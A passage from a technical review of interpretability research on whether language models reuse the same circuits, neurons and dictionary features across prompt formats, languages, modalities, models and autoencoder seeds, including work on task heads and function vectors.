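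They also checked whether each neuron had the same role in all three formats. Earlier work had found that arithmetic neurons follow simple rules, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder. A neuron can follow several rules at once. For addition, the sets of rules that neurons followed in two formats overlapped by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.32 after the researchers shuffled the labels. For multiplication, the figures were 0.76 and 0.57, so chance would produce much of that overlap.

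### Sums in digits and in number words

The overlap is much lower when the numbers are written as words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared sums such as "44 + 22 =" with the same sums written out in English, Spanish and Italian, across 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each format, the study took the top 1% of MLP neurons at the last token. The overlap with the neurons for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian.

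These scores are low, though they are 14 to 29 times the chance level of 0.005. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the average overlap between neuron circuits for different tasks reached 0.12. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but the circuits for adding in digits and adding in Italian do not look much more alike than the circuits for two separate tasks.

The contrast with Naganna and colleagues' results has two likely causes. Each prompt began with a solved example in the same format, so the models presumably answered number-word questions in number words, which changes the output tokens as well as the question. The models also usually got these questions wrong. Their median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English number words and 6.8% with Italian ones, and overlap was higher where accuracy was higher. De Varda and colleagues traced whatever answer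 the model gave, so some of the circuits they found for number words may be involved in failing to add.

### From rows of symbols to written reports

The prompts in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* differ more widely. One kind contains 200 symbols, a mixture of Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request for one of two words. Neither word is correct, but the model's preference between them shifts when the mixture changes from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs. The study searched Pythia-410M for small sets of attention heads that cause this shift.

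It then tested the heads on ordinary language. Each prompt gave 16 reports about something that could be in one of two states, such as open or closed, and asked whether more of them supported a particular state. Some reports were negative, so "the item is not closed" counted as support for "open". Including negative reports kept the total count of each word the same, so the model could not succeed by counting words. The model answered 77.2% of the questions correctly.

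Removing eight heads chosen using only meaningless symbols lowered this accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for eight random heads from the same layers. Removing eight heads chosen on the task itself, which uses written reports, lowered it by 15.2 points, so the heads chosen on symbols had about half the effect. In a larger set of tests, which added Pythia-1B and GPT-2, the drop ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points.

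Both kinds of prompt asked for "yes" or "no", so the heads might weigh evidence in any form, or they might only help to choose between those two words. The researchers say their results cannot separate these explanations. Another of their experiments suggests that the answer words matter a lot. They kept the symbols the same but changed the pair of answer words, then compared the heads chosen for the original pair ("various" and "successful") with those chosen for the new pair.

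| New pair of answer words | Effect removed by the original heads | Effect removed by newly chosen heads | Overlap between the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" and "no" | 77% | 81% | 0.61 |
| "A" and "B" | 70% | 86% | 0.39 |
| "cat" and "dog" | 38% | 64% | 0.24 |

The comparison is inexact because the sets can differ in size. But the best heads for "cat" and "dog" were mostly different even though the evidence in the prompt did not change, so at least part of what these heads do seems to concern the answer.

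### One question in three languages

Translating a prompt usually also changes its answer token. The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku also built attribution graphs for a question about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness. These features are active in many languages. Other features respond to the language of the prompt, for example to an opening quotation mark in a French sentence. The multilingual and language-specific features together activate an output feature for saying "large" in the prompt's language.

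The researchers tested each part by replacing it:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question.
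- They replaced the features that detect the language, and the model gave the original answer in the new language.

These swaps are better evidence of sharing than the graphs alone, because the later parts of the model had to use features from another language. But the synonym swap worked only at about four times the features' normal activation. Part of the step from opposites to largeness depends on where attention heads attend, which the graphs do not show.

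The amount of overlap depended on how the researchers counted it. Of the 27 features they had sorted into the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The same features can therefore be active in three languages but affect the answer to different degrees.

To test whether this held more generally, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese.

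Although the features in the middle were not specific to English, English was in one sense the default output. The shared features for largeness often raised the score of the English word directly, while other languages relied more on their own output features.

### Training models on different mixtures of languages

If shared features exist because most of the training text is in English, they should weaken when English is less common. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models. Four of them had 12 layers and learned from text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest split evenly between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth saw no English at all. The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread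 over the languages:

multilingual score = −(sum over languages of *p* × log *p*) ÷ log(number of languages)

Here *p* is a given language's share of the text sequences that activate the feature. With five languages, a feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

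The average was low in the early layers, rose steeply towards the middle and fell again near the output. The pattern was much the same for every mixture. Even the model trained without English had a peak, in layers 5 and 6, so shared features can form without English. A model with only four layers had similar scores in all of them, so the pattern may require a minimum number of layers. Llama 3.2 1B had the same rise and fall, apart from a jump in the last layer that the researchers think is a side effect of how they trained its transcoder.

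The score is an imperfect measure of shared circuits because a feature can be active in several languages without doing the same job in each. A feature for digits or commas, for example, could score close to 1. The comparison of translated paragraphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids this problem, because unrelated paragraphs would also share such features. The low scores in the earliest layers are also partly expected, since many features there respond to a single token, and most tokens belong mainly to one language.

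In graphs for individual prompts, the middle layers contained groups of features shared across several languages when the next word had a clear meaning, as in a list of the seasons, but the circuits were mostly specific to one language when the next word was a preposition. Prepositions often have no exact counterpart in another language, so there may be less for the model to share.

Near the output, a few features were active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. Harrasse and colleagues set these features to zero and added the corresponding features for another language. This moved the right word in the second language much higher in the model's ranking. Further changes were usually needed to make that word the top choice, so these features only partly determine the output language.

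The paper also reports that 77–84% of the features specific to another language overlap with those specific to English. This conflicts with its definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Two languages could then share a feature only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so the true overlap should be close to zero. The scores by layer do not depend on these figures.

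The language studies do not test the view that prompts share output features and reach them by different routes. That view concerns prompts with the same answer token, and "large" and its French and Chinese equivalents are different tokens. The studies' finding that the output features differ and the middle of the circuit is shared therefore does not contradict the view, though it may appear to.

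### The same task in text and in pictures

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In the most common design, a separate network turns the image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared text and image versions of five tasks in three such models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic, finding the colour of an object from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. Both versions asked for a single word or number, so the possible answers were the same.

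A component in this study was an attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular token position. For each task, the researchers took the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance, then divided it by position:

- **Data:** the image, or the text that describes the same thing.
- **Query:** the question, such as how many bananas there are.
- **Generation:** the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

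These parts are divided by token position, not by layer. The generation part, for example, includes components in any layer that act at the last token.

The image circuits were about twice as large as the text ones, so Nikankin and colleagues rescaled the overlap to make chance 0 and identical circuits 1:

rescaled overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) ÷ (1 − chance overlap)

They also exchanged each part between the two circuits and measured how well the resulting mixture worked.

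| Part of the circuit | Rescaled overlap | Effect of exchanging it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 0 | Performance fell to the level of a random replacement |
| Query | 0.12 | Little change |
| Generation | 0.38 | Little change |

The query result is the most surprising because the words of the question were nearly the same in both versions, yet the model used mostly different components to process them. Even so, the query parts of the image and text circuits could replace each other. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the different components do the same work, which is close to what Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words.

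Another explanation is that a few components account for most of the performance. If the two circuits share these components, either query part would succeed because of them, and the remaining components would hardly matter. Removing the shared components before the exchange would show whether the others can replace one another.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) extended the method to sound by comparing text and audio circuits in two models, and also corrected for circuit size. The overlap at the query was 0.54 to 0.68, far higher than for images. As with images, the query and generation parts of the circuits could replace each other, but the data parts could not. Models may therefore differ greatly in how many components they reuse for a question, while the division between reading the data and answering the question stays the same.

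### An attempt to repair the image circuit

The models usually did better with text than with images. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that the vectors for an image gradually become more similar to those for the matching text, but mostly in the later layers, after the question and answer positions have already taken information from the image. They therefore ran the model once, copied the image's vectors from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run, a method they call back-patching.

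It raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in one model to 17.8 points for judging mood in another. Extra processing from the second run could explain part of the gain, but the same treatment helped text prompts less in about 79% of cases, and repeating it usually lowered accuracy on images. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one for each task, so the average gain is probably too high unless they chose the layers on separate prompts.

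Later work suggests that the explanation may not apply to every model. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that image vectors in PaliGemma-3B barely change from layer to layer, which would leave back-patching with little to improve. Its main evidence is that inserting early image vectors into the late layers left the output almost unchanged, but this would also happen if the late layers no longer used the image. Inserting the same vectors into the middle layers is a better test, and it changed the output somewhat more.

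The depth at which images and text mix also depends on the model's design. *Through the LENS* (2026) divided the residual stream's vectors into many small neighbourhoods and counted the ones that contained both image patches and words. LLaVA had no such mixed neighbourhoods at layer 8, but they made up 5.7% of the total at layer 29. In another model, they made up 5.7% at layer 9 and only 0.7% at layer 18. The paper links the second model's early mixing to a design that adds image information directly to several early layers.

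### What changed along with the form

Input processing differed in every comparison that examined it. Processing near the output depended on whether the answer stayed the same.

| Comparison | Answer token | What the versions shared | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, code and word problems | Same | Neurons in the later layers, at the last token | Not tested before layer 16 |
| Digits and number words | Probably different | A small part of the top neurons at the last token | Most of those neurons |
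| Symbols and written reports | Same two options | Some heads that act at the last token | Other heads that matter for reports |
| Three or more languages | Different | Features in the middle layers | Features in the early and late layers |
| Text and images | Same options | The work done at the question and the last token, with partly different components | Processing of the data |

When the compared prompts have the same answer, the parts their circuits share near the output could belong to the task or could just produce those particular tokens. In the language studies, the answers are different tokens, so the shared features in the middle layers are stronger evidence that a model reuses part of a task's computation.

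Translating a prompt normally changes the language of both the question and the answer, so an ordinary comparison cannot show which one the late features depend on. The language swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to separating the two. The question stayed in one language, while the answer changed to another language but kept the same meaning. This suggests that the late features depend on the language of the answer.

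## Whether the findings carry over to other models and feature dictionaries

Researchers can test a finding about shared circuits by changing the form of the prompts, the model, or the feature dictionary used to measure the overlap, while keeping the other two fixed. If two prompts share parts in Gemma but not in Llama, the models differ. When the prompts share features in one dictionary trained on Gemma but not in another, the difference comes from how the dictionaries describe the model, because the model itself is the same.

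A finding about sharing between prompts holds in a second model if the same pattern of sharing recurs there, even if the parts involved are different. For example, two prompts could both use one set of ten heads in the first model and both use an unrelated set of ten in the second. Most comparisons between models test whether the same parts or the same algorithm appear in each, so they provide only indirect evidence about sharing between prompts.

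### Models in which researchers have measured overlap

| Study | Models | What the overlap compared |
|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | Components, edges and signals for versions of the IOI sentence |
| Makou and colleagues | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Edges for rare and common words |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma 2 2B | Features for questions about different entities |
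| Li and Subramani | Models of 2 to 4 billion parameters | Components, neurons and features for six tasks |
| Kisako and colleagues | Five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Edges for ten language and arithmetic tasks |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Several, including Gemma 3 12B | Circuits for different answer formats |
| Karne | Gemma 3 27B | Active features for paraphrases |
| De Varda and colleagues | 13 models, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | Neurons for sums in digits and in words |

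The largest of these models with a disclosed size has 32 billion parameters, but the study of it compared only MLP neurons at the last token. Anthropic compared the features active on translated paragraphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may be larger, but has not disclosed that model's size. For circuits that include attention heads, the largest model in the table is Gemma 3 12B.

It is unclear how overlap changes in larger models. Circuits for copying words generally overlapped less in the larger Pythia models, but translations shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

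### The same algorithm in different heads

The standard evidence that circuits recur comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which found circuits for four tasks in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. The attention heads in a circuit changed even after the model had learned the task. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 11.0 took over from head 5.9 in continuing sequences such as days of the week.

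To test whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers divided indirect object identification (IOI) into its three known steps. For each step they calculated:

importance = effect of removing the expected heads ÷ effect of removing every head that could act at that step

The score was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write directly to the names' scores. It stayed fairly steady through training and was also high in the larger models. The algorithm therefore seems to have stayed the same even when the heads that carry it out changed. But the test looked only for a known algorithm, and with a score of 50%, other algorithms could also be involved. The models also share their training data and architecture, so the finding may not hold for models that differ in either.

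Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their universal core, the edges shared by circuits for words of every frequency. In every Pythia model above 70 million parameters, the core contained a disproportionate number of heads with the attention pattern needed for copying. These heads attend to the word that followed the earlier occurrence of the current text. In Pythia-1.4B, the core contained all 25 of them. The core's edges had little effect on their own in that model, but they connected the same kind of head as in the smaller models.

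Retraining a model from a new random seed, which sets its initial weights, is a stricter test because everything else stays the same. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model. They trained 50 copies of each two-, four- and eight-layer variant and five copies of each twelve-layer variant. They then matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least stable. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but this comparison is rough because they used a different similarity measure for the stream.

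A list of shared heads from one training run may therefore not apply to another, especially in the middle layers. The prompts could still share heads to the same extent in both runs, but Bali and colleagues did not test this.

### Other model families

*Beyond Patching* (2026) comes closer to testing the pattern itself. It grouped about a dozen tasks by their circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The groups were the same in both models, except that linking a person to a profession belonged with the gendered-pronoun tasks in GPT-2 but was separate in Pythia. The heads common to all tasks were at different depths in the two models, and the causal evidence for them was marginal in Pythia. The grouping of prompts within a task can also differ between models. Franco and colleagues found that the IOI prompts fell into different groups in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma.

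*What, Where, and How* (2026) also found that depth varied between models. The layers that represented the structure of computer code were early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found larger differences. Xu compared Pythia 1B with two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through 8 of 64 alternative MLP blocks per layer. For IOI, Xu selected four types of head by their attention patterns, removed each type and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

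| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important type of attention head was different in each model. Across four tasks, no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had both the same main type of head and a similar effect from it.

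Some of this variety comes from how heads were selected and how their effects were measured. Removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed OLMoE's accuracy but cut the gap between the two names' logits from 3.95 to 0.95, so those heads mattered in OLMoE too. The Pythia result for name movers also seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name movers are important in the same model family. But they counted a head only if removing it hurt performance, while Xu selected heads by attention alone. Xu's set may therefore include heads that attend to the right name and lower its score, as some do in GPT-2.

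Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. This difference in the baseline is unexplained, but the prompts or the scoring must differ in some important way.

### Proof steps, where the task is controlled

Differences between circuits are easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what a task requires. Sheng and Fu trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step of a short proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A simple task might be to prove "p and q" from proofs of p and q. A combined task might be to prove "(p and q) or r" from the same two proofs, so the model must choose the left side and then prove it as before. The rules of proof stayed the same while the names and irrelevant premises varied at random.

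They compared circuits from an ordinary model and a sparse one, in which training had fixed 75% of the weights at zero. The result depended on what they counted:

| Items compared | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, with ties broken by head number | 0.666 | About 0.005 |
| Top ten heads, with ties broken at random | 0.028 | About 0.005 |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |
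| Top ten heads under a separate method without ties | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The first score is high because of the ties. Sheng and Fu ranked heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them, and many heads tied. Breaking ties by head number favours the same low-numbered heads in both models, whatever those heads do. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Sheng and Fu listed the set of selected heads among the stable results. In the revised version, they warn that this overlap depends on how ties are broken.

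The low scores compare two models, so they do not show that prompts within either model use separate circuits. Other results from the study concern prompts within one model. In the two groups of models that improved most on combined proofs during reinforcement learning, an average of 34% of a combined task's circuit in one group and 16% in the other lay outside the circuits for its simple parts, and the rest was reused. In one sparse model, removing the additional components lowered accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed above 99%. The model therefore seems to reuse the parts for simple proofs and add others that combine them.

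### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Feature overlap is also hard to interpret because many different dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well. The number of features, how many can be active at once, and the random seed all affect which dictionary training produces.

Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for saying "Austin", which is active on a question about the capital of Texas and on a question about a music festival. A second dictionary splits the same activity into two features, one for saying "Austin" as a capital and one for saying it as a venue. The two prompts then have an output-feature overlap of 1 in the first dictionary and 0 in the second, even though the model is the same.

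In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders with different random seeds on the same activations in the same order. They matched the features of each pair one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per dictionary, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000.

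The fraction of features shared between dictionaries fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, than for an older type that penalises total activity. Many features that appeared in only one dictionary still had a clear meaning, so a feature with a plausible description may not recur in another dictionary.

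### Subspaces that recur when features do not

A feature in one dictionary could fail to recur in another because the second dictionary missed the information, or because it divided the same information differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They checked how often each feature in one dictionary had a close match in the other 95. About 52% of the features had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

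The unstable features mattered less individually. Removing four times as many of them as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Many unstable features responded to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words.

Although these features rarely recurred individually, together they spanned much the same subspace (the set of directions that combinations of them can form) in each dictionary. Its effective dimension is 59–65% of the residual stream's, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Some overlap between subspaces this large is unsurprising, because almost any direction lies partly inside them. But the strongest directions in one dictionary's subspace also approximated those in the others well, which is better evidence of a shared subspace.

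Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data generated from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point in any direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds almost always recovered the first 80, but a feature from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, so each run learned a different set.

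### Removing matched features

Two features with similar vectors can have different effects on a model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) tested this by removing a feature, separately removing its match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second dictionary had random directions.

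The models were vision encoders, which turn images into vectors, so the percentages may not apply to language models. But Li's formula for the difference at the layer where the features are removed applies to any pair of dictionaries:

error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rc*ρ

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, ρ is the similarity of the features' activations across inputs, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible *r*, the error is 1 − (*c*ρ)², so it can be 0.25 or less only if *c*ρ is at least 0.87. Two features that just meet the usual matching threshold of 0.7 would fail this test even if they were active on exactly the same inputs. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs above the usual threshold failed.

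Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the features in the second dictionary. In the same setting, this raised the number of successful pairs only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. A feature's effect can be hard to recover from another dictionary, even with several features combined. One reason may be that the combination has to be active on the same inputs as the original feature and write in the same direction.

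### Transcoder features that resemble neurons

Attribution graphs usually use transcoders as their feature dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that some features were "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these made up 6–37% of the dictionary but 58–83% of feature activity. For all but one of the transcoders, they made up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. They were less common in early layers.

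Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of TopK transcoders from different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Features per transcoder | Recurred in the other seed | Of those, neuron features | Share of activity from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 30% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 14% |

Most of the activity came from features that a second run did not reproduce. A dictionary about 30 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many recurring features. A JumpReLU transcoder had many recurring features that were not neuron features, so the close link between recurring features and neuron features may be specific to TopK transcoders.

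Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP block responds to small changes in its input. Other features can still be useful. To answer a question about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to red. It is less certain that the model uses such combinations as units.

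### Comparing what the features write

These results matter for the claim that prompts share output features, because feature overlap treats two features as entirely different even if their decoder vectors are almost the same. An alternative is to add up what the active features write for each prompt and compare the totals. The dot product of two prompts' writes is a sum over every pair of features, one from each prompt:

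similarity = sum over pairs of (first activation × second activation × first decoder · second decoder)

Feature overlap counts only pairs of identical features. Suppose the dictionary has split "say Austin" into two features with decoders (0.98, 0.2, 0) and (0.98, −0.2, 0). One prompt activates the first and the other activates the second, both at strength 5. The feature overlap is 0, but the cosine similarity of the writes is 0.92. If each prompt activates several such features, researchers can instead compare the subspaces that the decoders span.

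On the twelve "during" prompts that Ameisen and colleagues tested, the model could therefore have written nearly the same vector to the residual stream, even though no feature was active on all of them. But when prompts have the same answer, the model always writes partly along that answer's unembedding vector. The similarity would be informative only if the writes also agreed in other directions, or agreed more than those on unrelated prompts with the same answer.

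The same correction applies to the upstream features, where the view predicts low overlap. Neuron features are rarer in early layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that features in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 were generally less stable there. Low overlap upstream could therefore mean that the model takes different routes for different prompts, or that the dictionary has split one route into several features. Measuring both feature overlap and the similarity of the prompts' writes in several dictionaries with different seeds would help distinguish these explanations. If the writes remained similar in every dictionary while the feature overlap varied, the apparent difference in routes would come largely from the dictionary.

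## Whether sharing explains how well a model answers

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used several different prompts to ask Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of the same words, and found that its accuracy could differ by a factor of four depending on the prompt. This may be because a failed prompt activates the same parts of the model as a successful one, but more weakly, or because it leads the model to use different parts.

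A model can be equally accurate on prompts that use different circuits. GPT-2 small answers over 99% of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts correctly, even though different families of these prompts use partly different circuits. To explain failures, researchers have to compare circuits with accuracy, then change what a circuit does and check whether the answer changes.

### Heads whose output names the task

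Yang and colleagues compared prompts that state the task as an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that only give worked examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They tested 13 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 17 simple tasks, including naming a capital, giving an antonym and translating a word. Their main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions.

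Each attention head's contribution was examined by multiplying its output by the unembedding and listing the ten tokens it raised most. For some heads, these included words that describe the task rather than answer it, such as "cities" and "towns" on prompts about capitals, and "opposite" and "reverse" on prompts about antonyms.

The researchers wrote a list of descriptive words for each task. A head counted as a "lexical task head" for one style of prompt if its top ten tokens included a word from the list for at least 10% of the prompts. They also identified "retrieval heads", which had the correct answer among their top ten tokens.

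On prompts that the model answered correctly, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were common to both styles. If both styles had the same number of heads, the Jaccard overlap would be 0.57. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks mostly used different ones. But a head shared by two tasks can write something different in each. For example, head 16.25 produces "cities" on prompts about capitals and "companies" on prompts about who makes a product.

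Some heads might qualify just by copying a word from the instruction, which often names the task. However, copying cannot explain the heads that qualify in both styles, because the examples for the capitals task never contain the word "city". Using the same word list for both styles is a more serious concern. It selects heads that do similar things, so part of the 73% may come from how qualifying heads are defined. The exact words seem to matter less, because using lists written by three other language models led to comparable heads.

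### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Yang and colleagues next tested whether the heads have the same function in both styles. They averaged each head's activation over many prompts of one style, then inserted the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which specifies no task. Averaging over many countries should preserve the information that the task is to name a capital and remove most of what is specific to any one capital. They also multiplied the averages by various factors to see how strong they needed to be.

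Averages from worked examples and from several differently worded instructions raised accuracy by similar amounts. As a control, the researchers took averages from a related task, such as prompts about a country's currency, and inserted them into the same heads. These did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share some of the heads. The heads therefore carry a signal that is specific to the task but works regardless of the prompt style it came from.

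The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the necessary information must reach the answer another way. In three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park, they recovered 12% to 50%.

For a few tasks, the averages could also carry information about the answer. The musicians task has only four possible answers (guitar, piano, violin and trumpet), so an average over its prompts might favour the most common one. This is much less likely for the capitals task, where nearly every prompt has a different answer.

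The method also worked on longer outputs. Strengthening heads associated with Python made the model switch from writing JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. At higher strengths, the model only repeated the word "Python". These heads write in a direction that raises the score of the task's name, so strengthening them too much can make the model output the name instead of doing the task.

### Weak activation on failed prompts

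When the model answered a prompt correctly, more lexical task heads tended to be active, and their outputs tended to be larger on average. In 14 of the 17 tasks, as worked examples were added to the prompt, accuracy rose along with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers chose the heads because they were active on successful prompts. Unless the comparison used new prompts, the heads would probably be somewhat less active on failed ones anyway. Extra examples also change much else in the model.

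Yang and colleagues therefore took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the heads' activations with averages from successful prompts. Scaling up these averages corrected some answers. More retrieval heads then had the right answer among their top tokens, and each retrieval head raised that answer's score further. This supports a two-step account in which some heads supply the task and others use it to select one fact about the subject.

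The model had answered every prompt wrongly before the repair, so the repair could raise accuracy but not lower it. Strengthening an equal number of other heads would show how much of the gain depends on these particular heads.

Some failures had a more specific cause. In one prompt, the model had to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, a film car, after seeing the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea". It answered "America" instead of "Dodge", presumably because North Korea could be either the maker or the country of the Hwasong-6 missile. Compared with prompts that had clear examples, prompts with this ambiguous example activated the heads for naming a maker less and the heads for naming a country more.

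The same pattern appeared when the model had to select a number from a list. With clear examples, it chose the even number 94% of the time. When the examples also fitted the rule "choose the first number", it never chose the even one. But both rules are valid for the ambiguous prompt, so the score of 0% reflects the model's preference between them and is not evidence of a failure.

### Function vectors

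Earlier research on how models represent a task gave a different impression of how much the two styles share. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry information about the task shown in worked examples. To find them, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was unclear, then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts:

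effect of a head = probability of the right answer with its average output inserted − probability without it

They averaged this effect over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest values, ten in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task's prompts. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model can make the model perform the task without examples. In GPT-J, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.

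The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed the prompt 'The word "x", means', adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. A vector taken from worked examples can therefore affect many kinds of prompt, but this does not show that the model produces the same vector when it reads an instruction.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from instructions as well as from examples. In place of shuffled examples, they used text that did not describe the task, such as unrelated passages or instructions for other tasks. The resulting vectors raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But most of the top attention heads for instructions differed from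 those for examples. Of the top 20 for each style, seven were shared in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B.

Two random lists of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share 0.4 heads on average. The two lists here shared four, which is ten times that but only a fifth of each list. The shared heads were mostly in later layers, where activations for the two styles were also more alike.

Davidson and colleagues then combined the heads chosen for one style with the activations from the other. Heads chosen for instructions with activations from examples generally worked better than the reverse. They conclude that the instruction heads play a small part when the prompt gives examples, while the example heads are less helpful for instructions. If both styles relied on one mechanism, it should not have mattered much which style supplied the heads and which the activations.

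Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone, which could mean they carry different information. But in some models, adding one vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger signal.

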